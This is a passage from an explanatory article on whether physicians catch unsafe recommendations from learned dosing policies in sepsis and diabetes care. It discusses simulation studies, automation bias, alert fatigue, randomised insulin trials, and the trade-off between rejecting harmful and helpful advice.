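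Measuring each term separately shows what to improve, but the separate estimates are less precise. If experts caught 32 of 40 unsafe recommendations, the 95% lower limit on their catch rate is only 67%.

Some methods use records of how experts answered past cases, together with the correct answers. *No Need for Learning to Defer* (2025) uses each expert's record to decide whom to consult. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), the expert first writes down a set of plausible answers. A program then removes unlikely answers and adds ones the expert may have overlooked. It sets the threshold for each step using past cases for which both the expert's set and the correct answer are known.

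The user chooses two guarantees, for example that the final set keeps the correct answer at least 95% of the time when the expert included it, and adds it at least 70% of the time when the expert did not. If the expert includes it for 80% of patients, the final set contains it for at least 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. Unlike KnowNo's guarantee, this one doesn't assume that the expert is right. But someone still has to choose from the set, and the method requires past cases where the correct answer is known, which is often possible for a diagnosis but rarely for a dose.

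Noorani and colleagues also point out that experts adapt. A doctor who learns that the program is good at spotting overlooked answers may start proposing shorter lists. The old calibration data then no longer represent the new cases. The online version of their method adjusts its thresholds whenever a correct answer becomes known. A hospital that relies on a sample of joint decisions would have to repeat the measurement as its staff get used to the system.

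## Do experts catch unsafe recommendations, and do patients benefit?

The 80% catch rate in the previous section was invented, but *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) measured an actual rate for sepsis dosing. A catch rate doesn't measure whether patients do better with the policy than without it. Finding that out requires trials with patients.

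### The Imperial College simulation

At Imperial College London, 38 intensive-care physicians each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, which made 228 trials. The room had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each trial went as follows:

1. The physician assessed the patient and chose hourly doses of fluid and norepinephrine.
2. A screen showed recommended doses with four kinds of explanation, such as the data that had most influenced the advice.
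3. The physician chose doses again and could ask for a senior colleague's opinion.
4. The physician said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Each physician received four safe ones and two that were dangerously high or low.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones. They asked for senior help instead of stopping the recommendation in another seven unsafe cases, and counting those raises the 83% to 92%.

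The 92% isn't comparable with the 29%, because the figure for safe advice leaves out requests for help, which physicians made in 36% of safe cases. The 92% is also based on the assumption that the senior colleague would have rejected the advice. This matters little here, because the total would still be 91% if seniors caught 83% of the cases passed to them. But physicians asked for help about as often in the unsafe cases they failed to stop (7 of 13) as in all unsafe cases (57%), so a request for help was not a sign that they had noticed something wrong.

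Physicians with less than five years in intensive care asked for a second opinion far more often than their seniors (70% against 28%). The junior physicians stopped 79% of unsafe advice themselves, or 94% counting the cases where they asked for a second opinion. The higher figure depends on a colleague being available to consult, including at night.

In half of the unsafe cases, the "nurse" then tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave in and allowed the unsafe doses.

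A physician can reject a dangerous dose and still prescribe something closer to it than they had planned, an effect that a hospital would miss if it counted only overrides. After unsafe advice, physicians changed their own vasopressor dose by 0.08 µg/kg/min on average, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Those who changed their dose most tended to be the ones who asked for help.

### Where the physicians looked

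*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the gaze of only 19 of the same physicians, because the tracking glasses did not work well enough for the other half. Unsafe advice drew more attention. The physicians' eyes came to rest on the AI screen an average of 962 times per case when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe.

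Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicians also did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often in unsafe cases, as they might have done to work out what was wrong.

Nagendran and colleagues conclude that explanations did not appear to rescue decision-makers from unsafe advice. This describes their results fairly, but the experiment was very unlikely to show otherwise. It had too few participants to detect a moderate difference, and each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so even a physician who read them closely would have learned little about which doses were dangerous.

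Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at the explanations. Satisfaction surveys are therefore weak evidence that an explanation has any effect.

### Would doctors do as well on a real ward?

Most features of the experiment probably made the catch rate higher than it would be in practice.

| Feature of the experiment | Likely error in the 83% |
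|---|---|
| The unsafe doses were extreme | Too high, since many real errors would be subtler |
| Physicians had no time pressure and took about five minutes per patient | Too high |
| Physicians chose their own doses before seeing the advice | Too high, if a real system shows its advice at once |
| A third of the recommendations were unsafe | Too high, if people check less carefully when errors are rare |
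| Physicians knew that nobody had tested the tool prospectively | Too high, since an approved product would invite more trust |
| Researchers wrote the advice | Probably too high, since gaps in the record can mislead a real policy and the doctor alike |
| Physicians made one decision per patient | Too low, since a real team can see a patient getting worse and change the dose |
| Physicians prescribed hourly doses, although they usually set targets for nurses | Too low, since the task was unfamiliar |

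Festor and colleagues acknowledge that extreme doses could inflate the result. Together, these points make 83% an optimistic figure for one doctor checking one recommendation. It is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 75% to 91%.

Physicians knew the tool was unproven, which probably raised the 29% as well by making them warier of good advice. Some of those rejections may also have been ordinary disagreement between doctors. Before seeing any advice, the 19 physicians in the eye-tracking analysis chose fluid doses that differed from the group's mean for the same patient by an average of 217 mL an hour. The study did not measure how often they would have stopped a colleague's plan, so we can't say how much of the 29% reflects distrust of software.

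### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Experiments on diagnosis, where a correct answer exists, have found that doctors catch a much smaller share of bad suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for the inexperienced ones. These radiologists saw the suggestion while forming their judgement, whereas the physicians at Imperial had already committed to a dose. That difference may explain part of the gap, and it suggests asking doctors for their own plan before showing them a recommendation.

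Explanations seem to help clinicians only slightly when a model's advice is wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them.

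Festor and colleagues recommend training clinical teams in what a system can and cannot do, but training does not remove the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received a language model's advice with errors planted in half of the cases scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for those who received the unaltered advice. Because all the physicians had been trained, the trial can't show whether training reduced the effect of the errors.

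Alert fatigue causes the opposite mistake, where people dismiss good warnings because they get so many. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary-care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit. The study was observational, and visits with many reminders may differ in other ways. Still, a sepsis policy that issued advice every four hours would produce 120 recommendations a day in a 20-bed unit, so the hospital would need to decide which ones should interrupt clinicians.

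Even an accurate alert may not help patients. F. Perry Wilson and colleagues (2021) studied 6,030 hospital patients with acute kidney injury, randomly assigning half to have their doctors alerted to the injury. Overall, the alerts did not reduce the combined rate of worsening injury, dialysis and death. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the others. This subgroup was small and the difference may be partly due to chance, but nobody could have predicted it by checking whether the alerts were correct.

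### The evidence ladder

Zhao arranges the evidence for a learned policy in healthcare as a ladder with six rungs. Higher rungs depend on the lower ones and do not replace them. A formal guarantee helps much more with some rungs than with others.

| Rung | Question | What a formal guarantee can add |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Do the states, actions and reward match the clinical decision? | Nothing, because the proof takes them as given |
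| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Little, because the proof assumes that the records are adequate |
| Estimation | Would the policy do better on average? | A limit on expected harm, with a stated δ |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | A worst case over the changes that the analyst specifies |
| Prospective study | Does the advice help in use? | Valid rules for analysing a trial and stopping it early |
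| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Alarms with a known false-alarm rate, and a test for each new version |

A *silent trial* comes between stress testing and a controlled study. The software runs on current patients, but staff do not see its output. The UK study of the AI Clinician was designed this way. A silent trial can show whether measurements arrive in time, how often the policy disagrees with the doctors, and whether the patients resemble those in the training data. It cannot show how doctors would respond to the advice or what would happen to patients who received the recommended doses.

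The next step is limited use under supervision, followed by a controlled trial if the risks permit. For low-risk actions such as messages to a patient's phone, researchers can randomise each decision, in what Zhao calls a micro-randomised trial. Randomising each vasopressor dose would be much harder to justify.

Zhao also asks researchers to name the highest rung they have reached. This would help with VentPilot, a policy for ventilator settings that Lee and colleagues published in October 2026. They trained it on the records of 3,002 adults and tested it on the records of 283 patients at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. Patients whose care more closely resembled its recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. (A ventilator-free day is one on which the patient is alive and breathing without the machine, usually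 counted over four weeks.)

Three to five extra ventilator-free days would be a large benefit, but VentPilot did not guide treatment for any patient in the comparison. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) points out that agreement with the algorithm may be more common in patients who are easier to manage. Fitted Q-evaluation also favoured VentPilot over the clinicians, but it is open to the same confounding. Both results therefore belong on the estimation rung. Lee and colleagues call for further clinical evaluation.

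### Trials with patients

The best prospective evidence for learned dosing is for insulin. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a policy in successive stages. They trained it on 119,941 days of treatment from 12,981 hospital patients. One part predicts a patient's glucose, and the other learns dosing by trial and error on those predictions while imitating clinicians, which keeps its doses within their usual range.

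Wang and colleagues then compared the policy's doses with those of 15 physicians, using an expert panel's doses as the reference. The policy was off by 1.18 units on average, which was better than junior physicians (1.46) and intermediate ones (1.27) but worse than senior ones (0.95). Endocrinologists also reviewed its advice for 20 current patients. When they reviewed it again at least two weeks later, they were willing to adopt 77.5% of it, more than in their first review. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to growing trust, but growing automation bias would produce the same result.

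Finally, 16 patients received five days of treatment guided by the policy. Physicians were free to refuse its advice but followed 90.2% of it. Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L between the first and last day, and no patient had severe low blood sugar. But there was no control group, and glucose would probably have improved under ordinary care too, because these patients had been admitted for poorly controlled glucose. Observing no severe events in 16 patients is also compatible with a true rate of up to 17%.

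Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial with a control group, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*. They randomised 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three Chinese hospitals to five days of either insulin doses recommended by the software and confirmed by physicians, or doses chosen by senior endocrinologists.

| | Software with physicians | Senior endocrinologists |
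|---|---|---|
| Patients | 75 | 74 |
| Time with glucose in the target range | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Patients with glucose below 40 mg/dL | 0 | 0 |

After statistical adjustment, time within range was 2.7 percentage points higher with the software, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points lower to 8.0 points higher. The trial was designed to show that the software was no more than six points worse than senior specialists, and it did. It did not show that the software was better, but software that matches senior specialists would be valuable in a hospital that has none.

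This is much stronger evidence than a retrospective comparison because patients were randomly assigned. It supports learned dosing in general more than reinforcement learning specifically, since Ying and colleagues describe their system only as AI and machine learning. The trial also excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, and physicians reviewed the advice once a day on morning rounds. Clinicians treating septic shock cannot exclude such patients or wait for a daily review.

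The physicians accepted 752 of the software's 760 recommendations. The advice may have been so good that they rarely had reason to refuse it, or they may have largely stopped checking. The glucose results make the first explanation plausible for most of the advice, but a handful of bad doses among 752 would barely change the averages. Measuring how often physicians catch bad advice requires giving them bad advice deliberately, which would be unethical with real patients. Researchers therefore have to use simulations to measure whether doctors catch errors and trials to measure whether patients benefit, and no single study has done both for the same system and staff.

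Near-total acceptance also affects later research, because records in which doctors followed 99% of the advice offer little support for evaluating any other policy.

Other trials show that results depend heavily on the type of system. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, a review, describes a 13-week trial with 319 participants. Automated pumps lowered HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, by 0.6 percentage points more than the participants' existing treatment did. Doctors did not approve each dose, so the trial tested the automation itself. But engineers generally build such controllers around models of how glucose responds to insulin rather than by fitting a policy to clinicians' past decisions. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials,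 warns that "AI-assisted" covers many different methods.

*Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes* reports a pilot study of drug dosing for high blood pressure and diabetes. Physicians received the software's recommendation at each monthly visit and made the final decision, and the study recorded whether they agreed. Patients had to leave the active phase if another drug for the same condition changed, because the software then needed recalibration. In septic shock, other treatments can change within the hour.

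The published evidence for learned policies in sepsis still comes mainly from retrospective studies. Evidence for conventional treatment is also thin. According to CHEST Physician, no randomised trial has identified the best time to start vasopressin. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal by intensive-care clinicians, raises the possibility that a more individualised rule for starting the drug would show benefits that earlier trials missed. A trial could test this directly by comparing the learned rule with usual care.

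### The cost of each mistake

Doctors who oversee a policy can accept harmful advice or reject good advice. Rejecting good advice gets less attention because the patient then receives ordinary care, and nobody blames the software for that. But if the policy is better than ordinary care, patients are worse off each time a doctor rejects a good recommendation.

Take the earlier policy with 50 unsafe recommendations in 1,000, and suppose that doctors review all of them and stop advice at the rates in the simulation. They stop about 42 unsafe recommendations and 276 safe ones. Let h be the average harm from following an unsafe recommendation instead of the doctor's own plan, and b the average benefit from following a safe one. Compared with giving every recommended dose automatically, oversight does more good than harm if

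0.83 × 50 × h > 0.29 × 950 × b, or h > 6.6 × b.

The condition probably holds for vasopressors, because a dangerous dose can kill within hours while a slightly better one may help only a little. But if only 1% of the recommendations were unsafe, h would have to be about 35 times b for the condition to hold. As the policy becomes safer, it matters more that doctors reject advice selectively. The calculation treats all safe recommendations alike, although doctors may mostly reject those that would have helped least.

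If the policy is no better than the doctors, b is zero and rejecting its safe advice does patients no harm. Nobody knows b for sepsis. The simulation can't be used to estimate it, because the researchers classed advice as unsafe if most clinicians would consider it inappropriate. A policy that improves on current practice must sometimes differ from it, and some of its best recommendations may look wrong to experienced doctors. If a physician in the simulation had stopped such a recommendation, the researchers would have counted it as catching an error.

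Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma" and answer that doctors must judge how reasonable each recommendation is. That is sensible for extreme doses but less helpful for moderate departures from usual practice because, as *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* notes about sepsis treatment, a doctor can't necessarily know at the time which decision is better. A trial could show which is better on average. Doctors would write down their own dose before a computer decided at random whether to show them the advice. The hospital would then learn how often the advice changed treatment and whether patients did better when doctors saw it.
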